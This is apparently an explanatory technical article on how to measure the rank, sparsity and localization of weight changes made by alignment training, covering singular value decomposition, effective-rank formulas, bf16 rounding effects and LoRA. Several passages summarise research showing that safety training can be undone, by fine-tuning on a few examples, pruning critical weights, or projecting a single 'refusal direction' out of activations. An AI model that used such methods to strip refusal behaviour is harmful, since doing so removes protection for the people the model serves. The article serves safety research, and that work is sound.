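# Measuring the Rank and Localization of Alignment Weight Updates

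## What it means to call an alignment update low-rank or localized

Alignment training teaches a language model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It does this by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes. A growing body of research examines how many independent directions this change uses and where in the network it occurs. Much of this work describes the change as "low-rank" or "localized". Each term covers several distinct findings, and evidence for one finding is often weak evidence for the others.

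### Weight matrices and alignment training

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of a few dozen layers identical in structure. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Most of the computation in both blocks is multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices. The attention block has query, key, value and output matrices. The MLP has two matrices in the design that *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes, and three in the newer Llama and Qwen models.

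A matrix W turns an input list x into an output list Wx. The entry in row i and column j sets how strongly the j-th input number affects the i-th output number. Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta often used in this research, has attention matrices that are 4,096 by 4,096, so each holds about 16.8 million weights.

Pretraining first sets these weights by training the model to predict the next word or word fragment across a vast collection of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes the classic next steps. People wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. People then ranked several of the model's outputs, and the researchers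 used those rankings to train the model further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. Human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Many developers now use preference training methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which learn from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate model to score them.

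The base model is the model before the training that makes it follow instructions and refuse, and the aligned model is the model after it. For each weight matrix, the weight update is a subtraction:

ΔW = W(after training) − W(before training)

"Before" means the model that training started from, so a three-stage pipeline yields one update per stage and an overall update. Since (W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx, the aligned matrix's output is the old matrix's output plus ΔWx, so ΔW fully determines how the output changes for any given input x. ΔW is usually small relative to W. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) found updates between 1% and 13% of the size of the weights they modify across seven released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

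### Splitting an update into directions

The main tool for describing ΔW is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of very simple ones. Here is a made-up update with four entries, and its decomposition:

```
| 3  0 |     | 1.5  1.5 |     |  1.5  -1.5 |
| 4  5 |  =  | 4.5  4.5 |  +  | -0.5   0.5 |
```

In each piece on the right, one row is a multiple of the other. The first piece depends only on the sum of the two inputs and adds to the two outputs in the ratio 1 to 3. The second depends only on the difference between the inputs and adds to the outputs in the ratio 3 to −1. Each piece therefore pairs one input direction with one output direction, and its strength is its singular value, which is √45 ≈ 6.7 for the first piece and √5 ≈ 2.2 for the second. The energy of the matrix is the sum of its squared entries (9 + 0 + 16 + 25 = 50), which equals the sum of its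 squared singular values (45 + 5). The first piece accounts for 45 of the 50, or 90%.

A 4,096 by 4,096 update splits the same way into up to 4,096 pieces. Its rank is the number of pieces with a singular value above zero, and its spectrum is the list of singular values in decreasing order. The few largest values form the head of the spectrum, and the rest form the tail.

Strict rank is of little use on real updates, because training that is free to move every weight leaves almost no singular value at exactly zero. Researchers who call such an update low-rank nearly always mean that it has a low effective rank, which is a soft count of the directions the matrix really uses. There are several such counts, and they can give very different values for the same matrix.

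The exception is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, where the rank is low by construction. Hu and colleagues freeze the original matrix and train only two thin ones, B and A, whose product is the update, ΔW = BA. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the rank of ΔW cannot exceed eight, and for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs to adapt has a low "intrinsic rank", and they reported that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, where full rank was 12,288. This is evidence that a low-rank update can suffice for the tasks they tried, but not that unrestricted training produces one. A low rank measured on a LoRA update mostly reflects the limit chosen before training.

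### Why the size of the change matters for safety

Researchers are interested in these measurements largely because safety training is so easy to undo. They use two numbers to track the damage. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Papers often call it the attack success rate, even when the requests are plain and involve no trick. Utility is performance on ordinary tasks unrelated to safety. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured harmful compliance with 100 harmful instructions and utility as average accuracy on six standard tests. They counted any response without the usual refusal phrases as compliance, so a model damaged until it produced gibberish would score as fully compliant. This is one reason the harmful compliance rate means little without a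 measure of utility.

In the same paper, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on ten examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, raised its harmful compliance rate from zero to 53%, and a hundred examples raised it to 94%. Deliberately harmful data raises the rate even faster. *RefusalGuard* (2026) cites several studies in which a small number of harmful examples increased harmful compliance disproportionately.

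A small safety mechanism would seem to explain this fragility, because if refusal depends on few weights, a modest disturbance might be enough to break it. Wei and colleagues found that about 3% of the weights were critical and suggested this as a possible reason. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) starts from the same idea.

Training on unrelated material weakens a model's safety, which is hard to explain if safety depends on only a few directions in weight space. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if an update points in a random direction among n weights, the share of its squared length that falls inside any fixed set of d directions is about d/n. For a thousand safety directions in a model with seven billion weights, that is one part in seven million, so a random update would leave safety almost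 unchanged.

They answer that the first steps of fine-tuning may miss the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the training objective then bends the path towards them. Under their conditions, the drift into those directions grows with the square of training time and the damage grows with the square of the drift, so early damage grows with the fourth power of time. The argument assumes that the new task and the safety directions are coupled in this way, and for simplicity it starts from a model that already fits its alignment goals perfectly. The small number of sensitive directions does not explain the damage by itself, because they are also the directions along which the aligned model's behaviour is most sensitive to change. They need not be the strong singular directions of ΔW, so a model could have only a few sensitive directions even if a diffuse update produced them.

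Besides fragility, the superficial alignment hypothesis gives researchers a reason to study these updates. The hypothesis, which Altaf traces to 2023 work by Zhou and colleagues, holds that alignment mostly teaches a model which style to answer in. If so, the change to the weights might be small and orderly, and some researchers have looked for evidence of this in the update's rank.

### Four claims and what would establish each

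Calling an alignment update low-rank or localized may mean any of four things: that the spectrum of ΔW is concentrated, that few entries changed, that the update can be compressed, or that the behaviour is causally concentrated. Each claim needs different observations to support it.

An update has a concentrated spectrum when a few directions hold an outsized share of its energy. To establish this, we need the singular values of ΔW and a baseline, at the least a random matrix of the same shape. In Altaf's supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, the strongest direction held on average 4.2% of an update's energy, compared with 0.6% for noise. The energy is concentrated, but nearly 96% of it still lies in other directions. To connect the concentration to alignment, we also need to compare it with a training run that has a similar model, optimizer and amount of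 training but no alignment content. These measurements use only the stored weights, without any prompts or responses, so they can't show anything about refusal on their own.

That few entries changed is a claim about sparsity, and the test is to compare the two models weight by weight and count the differences, stating how small a difference counts as none. People often treat this as another way of saying low-rank. It is an independent property, as four possible updates to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix make plain:

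| Update | Entries changed | Rank | Numbers needed to describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column of numbers times one row of numbers, none of them zero | 16,777,216 (100%) | 1 | 8,192 |
| Non-zero numbers on the diagonal, zero elsewhere | 4,096 (0.024%) | 4,096 (full) | 4,096 |
| A single changed entry | 1 | 1 | 1, plus its position |
| Independent random numbers everywhere | 16,777,216 (100%) | 4,096 (full) | 16,777,216 |

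The rank-one update in the top row changes every weight in the matrix, so a search for a small set of altered weights would find none. The diagonal update leaves 99.976% of the weights unchanged but has full rank. If its diagonal entries are all equal, its singular values are too, which makes its spectrum flatter than that of random noise.

Something close to the diagonal case occurs in practice. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. In the four models for which the paper reports rank, the update matrices had on average 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights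 unchanged.

The changed weights were also spread across the whole model. Nearly every matrix in every layer received a similarly sparse update, except for the small normalization layers, which hardly changed. The "small subnetwork" in that title is therefore a small share of the weights throughout the model. Some of the sparsity may come from rounding weights to low precision, which can erase small changes, but sparse and low-rank are different properties whatever the cause.

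An update is compressible if it can be replaced by one with a shorter description that preserves the behaviour. Checking this requires running the model, not just examining the spectrum. The test is to build the shortened update, add it to the weights that training started from, and measure harmful compliance and utility again. If both stay close to those of the aligned model, the update is compressible for that behaviour and to that degree. A truly low-rank or very sparse update passes automatically because it already has a short description, but an update can be compressible without being either. BitDelta, a 2024 method that Altaf discusses, keeps only the sign of each entry and one scale for each matrix, with little loss, and the result need not be sparse or low-rank.

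Causal concentration is the strongest of the four claims, and the fragility argument depends on it. It holds when removing a small, identifiable part destroys the behaviour and little else. A researcher would establish it by ablating that part and finding that harmful compliance rises sharply while utility barely changes. Removing other parts of the same size must not have the same effect, or the result would show only that the model tolerates little damage of any kind.

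A direction with little energy can still determine the model's behavior, so the ablation is necessary. In the two-by-two example, the first piece has 90% of the energy but responds only to the sum of the inputs. For the input (1, −1), that sum is zero, so the whole output, (3, −1), comes from the weak piece. If harmful requests happened to produce inputs of that kind, refusal would depend entirely on a direction that looks minor in any summary of the spectrum.

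A strong direction can also have a large effect without being specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful instructions, then kept only the part of each new update that lay within the strongest directions of the original alignment update. Compared with keeping random directions that retained the same energy, this improved mathematics performance more and made the harmfully trained models more harmful. They concluded that any change along the strong directions has a large effect, whatever its purpose.

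Some experiments fall between compression and causal concentration. Zong and colleagues copied selected matrices from an aligned model into its unaligned counterpart, applying ΔW only to those matrices. They tested the result on 30 requests from each of three test sets, all of which the aligned model refused and the unaligned model answered. In one pair of models, copying all the MLP matrices restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals, while copying all the attention matrices restored 5, 2 and 10. This is good evidence that the MLP part of the update can produce much of the refusal on its own. It is less clear whether the refusal is localized in any useful sense, because the MLP matrices in these architectures hold more than four times as many weights as the attention matrices. The transplant also caused the hybrid model to refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests. The experiment does not show whether the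 aligned model would stop refusing without the MLP part of the update.

"Removing a part" has two meanings in this literature. Taking a piece out of ΔW returns the affected weights to their values before alignment. Setting weights of the aligned model to zero, as Wei and colleagues did to locate their 3%, also deletes whatever pretraining stored in them. A weight can therefore be critical for safety in Wei and colleagues' sense even if alignment training never changed it.

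## Obtaining a valid weight difference

Subtracting one model's weights from another's gives a matrix with a spectrum and a rank even if the two models are unrelated or rounding has erased most of the changes made by training. Rank measures can't detect either problem, so both need to be checked for before any measurement.

### Confirming which checkpoint training started from

Developers often publish several checkpoints (saved sets of weights) for one model, and fine-tuning may not have started from the one labelled "base". Altaf found such a case in OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, by computing the cosine between sets of weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine between the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint and the main version of the released base model was 0.00 across all 112 matrices, so the two did not share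 their random starting weights. The fine-tuned model had a cosine of 0.995 with a checkpoint from a late phase of pretraining, published on a separate branch.

The mistake was not visible in the spectrum. The stable rank (total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction), as a fraction of its maximum, was 0.077 for the unrelated pair and 0.080 for the real update, compared with 0.336 for a random matrix of the same shape. Pretrained matrices have concentrated spectra, and so does the difference between two of them.

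The size of the difference is more informative. If two sets of weights have the same norm, the size of ΔW relative to W is √(2(1 − cosine)). A cosine of 0.995 implies an update about 10% as large as the weights, close to the 9.8% that Altaf measured, and a cosine of zero implies 141%. All seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models in that study had cosines of at least 0.99. Heavy training can also lower the cosine, so a low value doesn't always mean that the parent is wrong. Versions of Qwen2.5 specialized for code or mathematics, for example, had cosines of only 0.20 to 0.60 with their bases.

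A high cosine also doesn't show which of several closely related models is the parent. Two other late pretraining runs of OLMo 2 1B reached a cosine of 0.991 with the fine-tuned model. Altaf chose the third run because it was the only one used for the final 1B model. By the formula above, subtracting either of the others would give a difference with about 1.8 times the energy, and the excess would not come from fine-tuning.

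### How rounding erases small updates

Most released checkpoints store their weights in bfloat16, or bf16, a 16-bit number format. It has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits, which allows 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. The spacing grows with the size of the weight, from about 0.00006 near 0.01, a typical size for a language model's weights, to 0.0078 between 1 and 2. A change smaller than half the spacing rounds back to the old value, so a weight has to move by roughly 0.2% to 0.4% for its stored value to change.

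The damage depends on when the rounding happens. If training keeps the weights in bf16, every step below the threshold is lost, and a thousand such steps can leave a weight unchanged. Altaf's first runs did this, and 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. The usual remedy is mixed-precision training, which accumulates the steps in a 32-bit master copy and computes with a bf16 copy. After Altaf switched to 32-bit weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) discusses two alternatives that need no 32-bit copy. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, so that small steps are preserved on average, and Kahan summation stores the rounding error in an extra variable.

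This repair doesn't work on a released checkpoint, but two checks show how much rounding has affected it. The simpler check is to count the entries of ΔW that are exactly zero, where both checkpoints store the same value.

The other is to simulate a rounding floor. Altaf drew a random error of up to half the bf16 spacing for every weight, separately for the two checkpoints, and computed the largest singular value of the resulting noise matrix. Rounding alone cannot produce a stronger direction, so directions above the floor reflect real change. The count of zeros covers weights that barely moved, where the simulation exaggerates the noise because both checkpoints round to the same value and the errors cancel.

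Four of the released updates show the range:

| Update | Size relative to the weights | Entries exactly zero | Singular values above the rounding floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 14.0% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 1B, preference training (DPO) | 0.4% | 38.8% | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 51.6% | 3% |

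The last two OLMo stages changed the weights by about the smallest difference that bf16 can represent. If we count every singular value that is at least 1% of the largest, both updates have more than 90% of full rank, but rounding may have produced most of the directions this counts. Rounding has less effect on measures that depend mainly on the strongest directions, but Altaf still drew no conclusion about preference training from either stage.

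### Does reinforcement learning change only a small subnetwork?

Rounding also complicates the claim by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning makes nearly full-rank changes to only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. To test this, they retrained from the same starting point with the other weights frozen. With DPO, 94.0% of the resulting weights matched those from ordinary training. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps, 90.5% matched.

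Much of this agreement is automatic, since the frozen weights match by construction. In the released DPO and PRIME models, 81% and 77% of the weights were already unchanged. The test scores are better evidence that changes to the rest of the network were unnecessary. With those weights frozen, average accuracy was slightly higher, at 41.9% against 40.3% for DPO and 72.2% against 69.8% for PRIME.

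The size of the subnetwork depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. This tolerance discards real changes only to weights smaller than about 0.002, where neighbouring bf16 values are less than 0.00001 apart. In their appendix, a tolerance a thousand times stricter lowered the unchanged share of weights from 96% to 72% in one model and from 91% to 63% in another. At the stricter tolerance, the share ranged from 50% to 88% across the twelve models compared.

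*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) compares weights using a relative tolerance equivalent to checking whether their stored bf16 values are identical. It reports that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged in twelve models trained by reinforcement learning, and 0.6% to 18.8% in three trained by supervised fine-tuning. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning, under 40%, came from a model trained for more than 3,000 steps on a broad mixture of tasks. The twelve models learned mostly mathematics and code from automatically checkable rewards, so their figures are not direct evidence about safety training.

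Even an exact comparison of stored values misses changes too small for the number format to represent. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the same training steps in several formats. In one run on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 99.5% of the 32-bit master weights changed between consecutive synchronizations, but only 0.61% changed in bf16. The figure was 2.4% in a 16-bit format with finer spacing and 0.07% in an 8-bit format.

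In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain the gap through Adam, the optimizer used in most language model training. Adam rescales each gradient, so a typical step is about as large as the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. With a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction before its bf16 value changes. They found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same, so an unchanged value is poor evidence that training did not affect a weight.

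These figures are for single steps, and small steps can add up over a whole run, so a weight that still looks unchanged at the end must have finished very close to where it started. However, the sparsity largely disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. They also report that it mostly vanished with 32-bit storage in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). It is more accurate to say that reinforcement learning often moves most weights by less than a few tenths of a percent. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) still calls such updates sparse, but specifies that they are sparse at bf16 precision.

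Zhu and colleagues argue that precision is only part of the explanation. In their account, reinforcement learning keeps each change in the model's outputs small, the structure of the pretrained weights steers updates away from the most influential weights, and rounding then hides the smallest updates. As evidence, they compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one query matrix, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. When they rotated or rearranged some layers without altering what the model computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

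Rounding could also account for part of this. A small change is more likely to survive rounding when the weight itself is small, so the same small weights would tend to appear in every run, and rotating a matrix alters which of its entries are small. Zhu and colleagues found that the recorded changes favoured small weights. The overlap shows that the recorded changes are not randomly placed, but their placement could reflect a preference in training, a property of the number format, or both.

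Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to produce. Supervised training on a model's own selected answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. If they are right, sparsity is not specific to reinforcement learning. Miahi and Belilovsky identify the learning rate as the main control on sparsity, and note that reinforcement learning usually uses smaller rates than supervised fine-tuning. If we compare released models without accounting for the learning rate, we may attribute its effects to the training method.

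The nearly full rank is even harder to interpret, because rounding can produce it. Suppose that training adds 0.00002 to every entry of a matrix, which is a rank-one update. In bf16, weights above about 0.0078 in magnitude don't change at all, and smaller ones change to the representable value nearest the sum. The stored update is then irregular, because which entries change depends on the original weights, and such a matrix will usually have close to full rank. A sparse, full-rank stored update could therefore come from a dense, low-rank change.

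Results from Shenfeld and colleagues also weaken Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that sparsity might explain how well a model keeps its earlier abilities. Neither the sparsity of an update nor the size of the weight change consistently predicted forgetting. The shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task predicted it much better.

### Quantities that are easy to mistake for ΔW

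Many studies describe what alignment changed without measuring the weight update, ΔW, itself. Some instead measure the full weight matrix W before and after training. No singular value of W can change by more than the largest singular value of ΔW, so a small update leaves the strong directions of W nearly unchanged, even if it changes the model's behaviour substantially. Measurements of W therefore mostly describe pretraining.

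Researchers can also measure the shift in activations, the lists of numbers that pass between layers as a model processes a prompt. They run the same prompts through both models, subtract the base model's activations from the aligned model's, and make each difference one column of a matrix. This matrix depends on the prompts as well as the weights, and its rank cannot exceed the number of prompts.

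The measured rank of an activation shift also depends on formatting. People normally run an aligned model with a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and run the base model on plain text. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's then mixes the effect of alignment with the effect of the markers. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, measured this with 200 harmful requests and three pairs of models, counting the directions needed to hold 95% of the shift's energy. Giving both models the same template reduced the count from about 46 to 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 34 to 17 in Gemma-2-9B and from 34 to 16 in Qwen2.5-7B, so at least half of the apparent rank in each pair came from formatting.

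Matching the template corrects the rank but does not isolate refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024) defined the "refusal direction" as the difference between an aligned model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The strongest direction of the corrected shift had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with it. Most of the concentration came from an average shift shared by harmful and harmless prompts. When Nakamura subtracted the average shift on harmless prompts, the cosine rose to between 0.50 and 0.86. The low rank was also not specific to safety, since ordinary contrasts, such as English against French, had effective ranks only two to three times as high as the safety shift.

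A third quantity is the component that a researcher removes to disable refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, projecting a single direction out of the middle-layer activations reduced refusals from 99% of harmful prompts to almost none. We can make a similar edit to the weights by subtracting r(rᵀW) from a matrix W, which stops W from writing along the unit vector r. This edit has rank one because the researcher chose to remove one direction, and the alignment update that taught the model to refuse could still have used thousands of directions.

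### Measuring a LoRA update

With LoRA, the weight update is the product of the two thin matrices multiplied by a scale:

ΔW = (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank limit and α is a constant that the user sets. If α is 16 and r is 8, leaving out the scale α/r halves the update and divides its energy by four. Rank measures don't depend on overall size, so they would not change, but the size of ΔW relative to W would be wrong, as would any comparison with an adapter trained under different settings. Measuring B or A separately can't replace measuring the update, because different pairs of matrices can have the same product. For example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the update the same, and more complex changes to the pair can alter the spectrum of each matrix without affecting the product.

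It is best to compute the product from the original adapter files. If someone has added the adapter to the model and saved the result in bf16, subtracting the base weights recovers the update plus rounding error. A rank-eight update may then appear to have thousands of non-zero singular values, most of them below the rounding floor.

The user sets the maximum rank of a LoRA update before training, so a low rank is not a finding. It is more useful to measure how evenly the update is spread across the available directions, and whether that spread differs from that of a LoRA run without alignment content.

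A LoRA spectrum also cannot substitute for the spectrum of unrestricted training. Altaf cites work by Biderman and colleagues in which capturing 90% of the energy of a full fine-tuning update took ranks 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings. Altaf also cites work by Shuttleworth and colleagues in which LoRA introduced dominant directions that full fine-tuning did not. LoRA can still perform well despite these differences. Zhu and colleagues discuss a 2025 report by Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab in which even rank-one LoRA could match the performance of full reinforcement learning.

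## Computing the rank of an update

Every definition of effective rank starts from the update's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ, where n is the matrix's smaller dimension and so its highest possible rank. Researchers have no agreed way to reduce these values to one number, as noted in *Effective Rank of a Matrix*, a survey of the options on the Chinese-language blog kexue.fm.

### Five measures and their formulas

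The formulas use direction i's share of the energy, pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ², and its share of the summed singular values, qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ.

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ ≥ c·σ₁ | How many directions are at least a fraction c as strong as the strongest? |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | How few directions hold 90% of the energy? |
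| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | How many equally strong directions would be as evenly spread as these? |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | How many equally strong directions would make two random units of energy coincide as often? |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ = Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | How many times the strongest direction's energy is the total? |

Roy and Vetterli introduced the entropy measure for signal processing in *The Effective Rank* (2007). They wanted a rank that could take fractional values, so that an algorithm could reduce it gradually. Entropy, the sum −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, is zero when one direction accounts for the whole update and highest when all directions contribute equally. Taking the exponential turns it into a count of directions between 1 and the strict rank.

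The participation ratio is the inverse of Σpᵢ², which is the chance that two units of energy picked at random belong to the same direction. With k equally strong directions, that chance is 1/k, so the participation ratio is k.

If an update has k equally strong directions and no others, four of the five measures equal k. The fifth, the 90% energy rank, is about 0.9k because it includes only enough directions to reach 90% of the energy. As a fraction of the maximum rank, it therefore can't go much above 0.9, so a value of 0.54 is about 60% of the highest value possible.

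### One spectrum, five answers

Suppose an update has 1,000 singular values, one equal to 30 and the other 999 each equal to 1. The singular values sum to 30 + 999 = 1,029, and the total energy (the sum of their squares) is 900 + 999 = 1,899.

| Measure | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count, 1% cutoff | the cutoff is 0.3, and every value exceeds it | 1,000 |
| Threshold count, 10% cutoff | the cutoff is 3, and only the value of 30 exceeds it | 1 |
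| Entropy effective rank | exp(ln 1,029 − 30 ln 30 / 1,029) = exp(6.837) | about 932 |
| 90% energy rank | 90% of 1,899 is 1,709.1; the first direction supplies 900, and the remaining 809.1 takes 810 more | 811 |
| Participation ratio | 1,899² / (900² + 999) = 3,606,201 / 810,999 | 4.4 |
| Stable rank | 1,899 / 900 | 2.1 |

The entropy line is short because ln 1 = 0, so the 999 weak directions contribute only through the total of 1,029.

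This update has 100% of full rank, but its stable rank is about two. The strongest direction holds 47% of the energy, and the remaining 53% is spread evenly over 999 directions. The two results differ because the measures weight the strongest direction and the other 999 differently.

### How the Rényi family links the measures

Rényi entropies, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, make this weighting explicit. They lead to a family of effective ranks with one adjustable number, the order α:

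R_α = (p₁^α + p₂^α + … + pₙ^α)^(1/(1−α))

At order 0, every non-zero share becomes 1, so the formula counts the non-zero directions and gives the strict rank. At order 2, it gives the participation ratio. As α grows without limit, only the largest share matters and the result approaches 1/p₁, the stable rank. The formula is undefined at α = 1, but as α approaches 1, the result approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the energy shares. Altaf uses the family to connect three of the five measures, treating the threshold count as an approximate version of order 0.

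Raising the shares to a higher power widens the gap between strong and weak directions. In the worked spectrum, the strongest direction has 900 times the energy of any other. Squaring the shares raises that ratio to 810,000, so the strongest direction far outweighs 999 weak directions combined. Taking square roots instead reduces the original ratio to 30, so the weak directions together outweigh the strongest one.

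| Order α | Strongest direction's part of the sum Σpᵢ^α | R_α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 2.9% | 558 |
| 1 | 47% | 76 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 4.4 |
| ∞ | all of it, in the limit | 2.1 |

Altaf notes that R_α never rises as α increases, whatever the matrix. An update's stable rank therefore cannot exceed its participation ratio, so observing this ordering in a particular model is not evidence about that model.

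The energy rank and the entropy effective rank do not belong to this family. The energy rank depends on a fixed cutoff, and Roy and Vetterli's entropy effective rank uses the shares q instead of p.

### Singular values or their squares

The table's order 1 value, which is based on entropy, is 76, but the entropy effective rank of the same spectrum is 932. They differ only because the first is calculated from the squared singular values and the second from the singular values themselves. Squaring makes the shares more unequal, so the squared version can never be higher.

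The name "effective rank" is used for calculations with either squared or unsquared singular values. Roy and Vetterli used unsquared values, as do Altaf and Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*. According to kexue.fm, the literature often uses either, and the work on a language model called Moonlight used squared values. Effective ranks of 76 in one paper and 932 in another could therefore describe identical updates.

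Squaring the singular values can be justified when the matrix is a weight update. Roy and Vetterli showed that their measure gives the average number of significant dimensions in random vectors whose variances are the singular values. If the inputs to ΔW varied equally in all directions, the variances of its outputs would be the squared singular values, so the squared version would give the average number of significant output dimensions. But real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, and most published values for updates are easier to compare with the unsquared version. Stating the formula used is more important than choosing a particular one.

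A 90% threshold is ambiguous in the same way. Biderman and colleagues, whose results appear below, use 90% of the energy. The kexue.fm survey gives a version that applies the threshold to the square root of the energy share, so a 90% target requires only 81% of the energy. This lowers the energy rank of the worked spectrum from 811 to 640.

Rank measures are also named inconsistently. The Python library cr.nimble has a function called "effective_rank" that returns a threshold count. The kexue.fm survey traces stable rank to a paper that called it "numerical rank", a term that Altaf uses for a kind of threshold count. The survey also describes a measure called "intrinsic dimension", the sum of the singular values divided by the largest, which is 34 for the worked spectrum.

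### How the cutoff changes a threshold count

In the worked example, the threshold count falls from 1,000 to 1 as the cutoff passes 3.3%, the ratio of the weak singular values to the strong one. Real spectra decline gradually, so the count changes less abruptly, but the cutoff still has a large effect. Altaf fine-tuned two small models on instructions and applied three cutoffs to the updates. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the count was 97% of the maximum at a 1% cutoff, 89% at 5% and 79% at 10%. For SmolLM2-360M, it was 95%, 76% and 46% at the same cutoffs. The updates themselves give no basis for choosing one of these cutoffs as correct.

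Software defaults are usually much lower because they are meant to separate true zeros from calculation errors. The default in cr.nimble is the largest singular value multiplied by the precision of the number format and the longer side of the matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this is about 0.05% of the largest singular value in 32-bit arithmetic and less than a trillionth of it in 64-bit. At the 64-bit default, almost any direction that training or rounding has changed counts fully toward the rank.

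Mukherjee and colleagues reported nearly full-rank updates but do not state the cutoff they used. If it was a default based on numerical precision, their result means that very few singular values were indistinguishable from zero. We could infer almost nothing from it about how evenly the energy was spread, because the spectrum in the worked example would score 100% on the same test.

### The same disagreement in real updates

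Altaf's instruction-tuning runs show how much the rank measures differ. Each run trained all the attention and MLP weight matrices for three passes through 10,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The table gives averages over these matrices, with each rank measure as a fraction of the maximum possible rank.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count, 1% cutoff | 0.973 | 0.951 |
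| Entropy effective rank | 0.816 | 0.755 |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.439 |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.145 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Energy in the strongest direction | 4.2% | 8.3% |

The Qwen update has 97% or 10% of full rank, depending on the row. The choice of row also affects comparisons between models. The Qwen and SmolLM2 updates are almost the same by threshold count, but the Qwen update's stable rank is nearly four times as high.

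These updates are less extreme than the worked spectrum and also have a different shape. Removing the strongest direction from the worked spectrum would raise its stable rank from 2.1 to 999, because the remaining directions are equally strong. When Altaf removed the strongest direction from each matrix of the Qwen update, the average stable rank rose only from 0.097 to 0.126. The Qwen update has a group of strong directions that fall off gradually into a long tail, rather than a single outlier.

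Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) used the 90% energy rank in an earlier report of high-rank updates, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of Python code. In one 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix, capturing 90% of the update's energy took more than 1,500 directions. The rank was already 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks at the earliest checkpoint they examined, after 250 million tokens, and it grew with further training.

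Those updates came from continued pretraining, and Biderman and colleagues warned that instruction tuning might not produce such high ranks. Altaf's 0.541 suggests it can, at least in a much smaller model. They also warned that training may produce a high-rank update when a low-rank one would suffice. In their experiments with code instructions, LoRA with a rank of 256 scored 0.498 on a programming test, against 0.497 for full fine-tuning.

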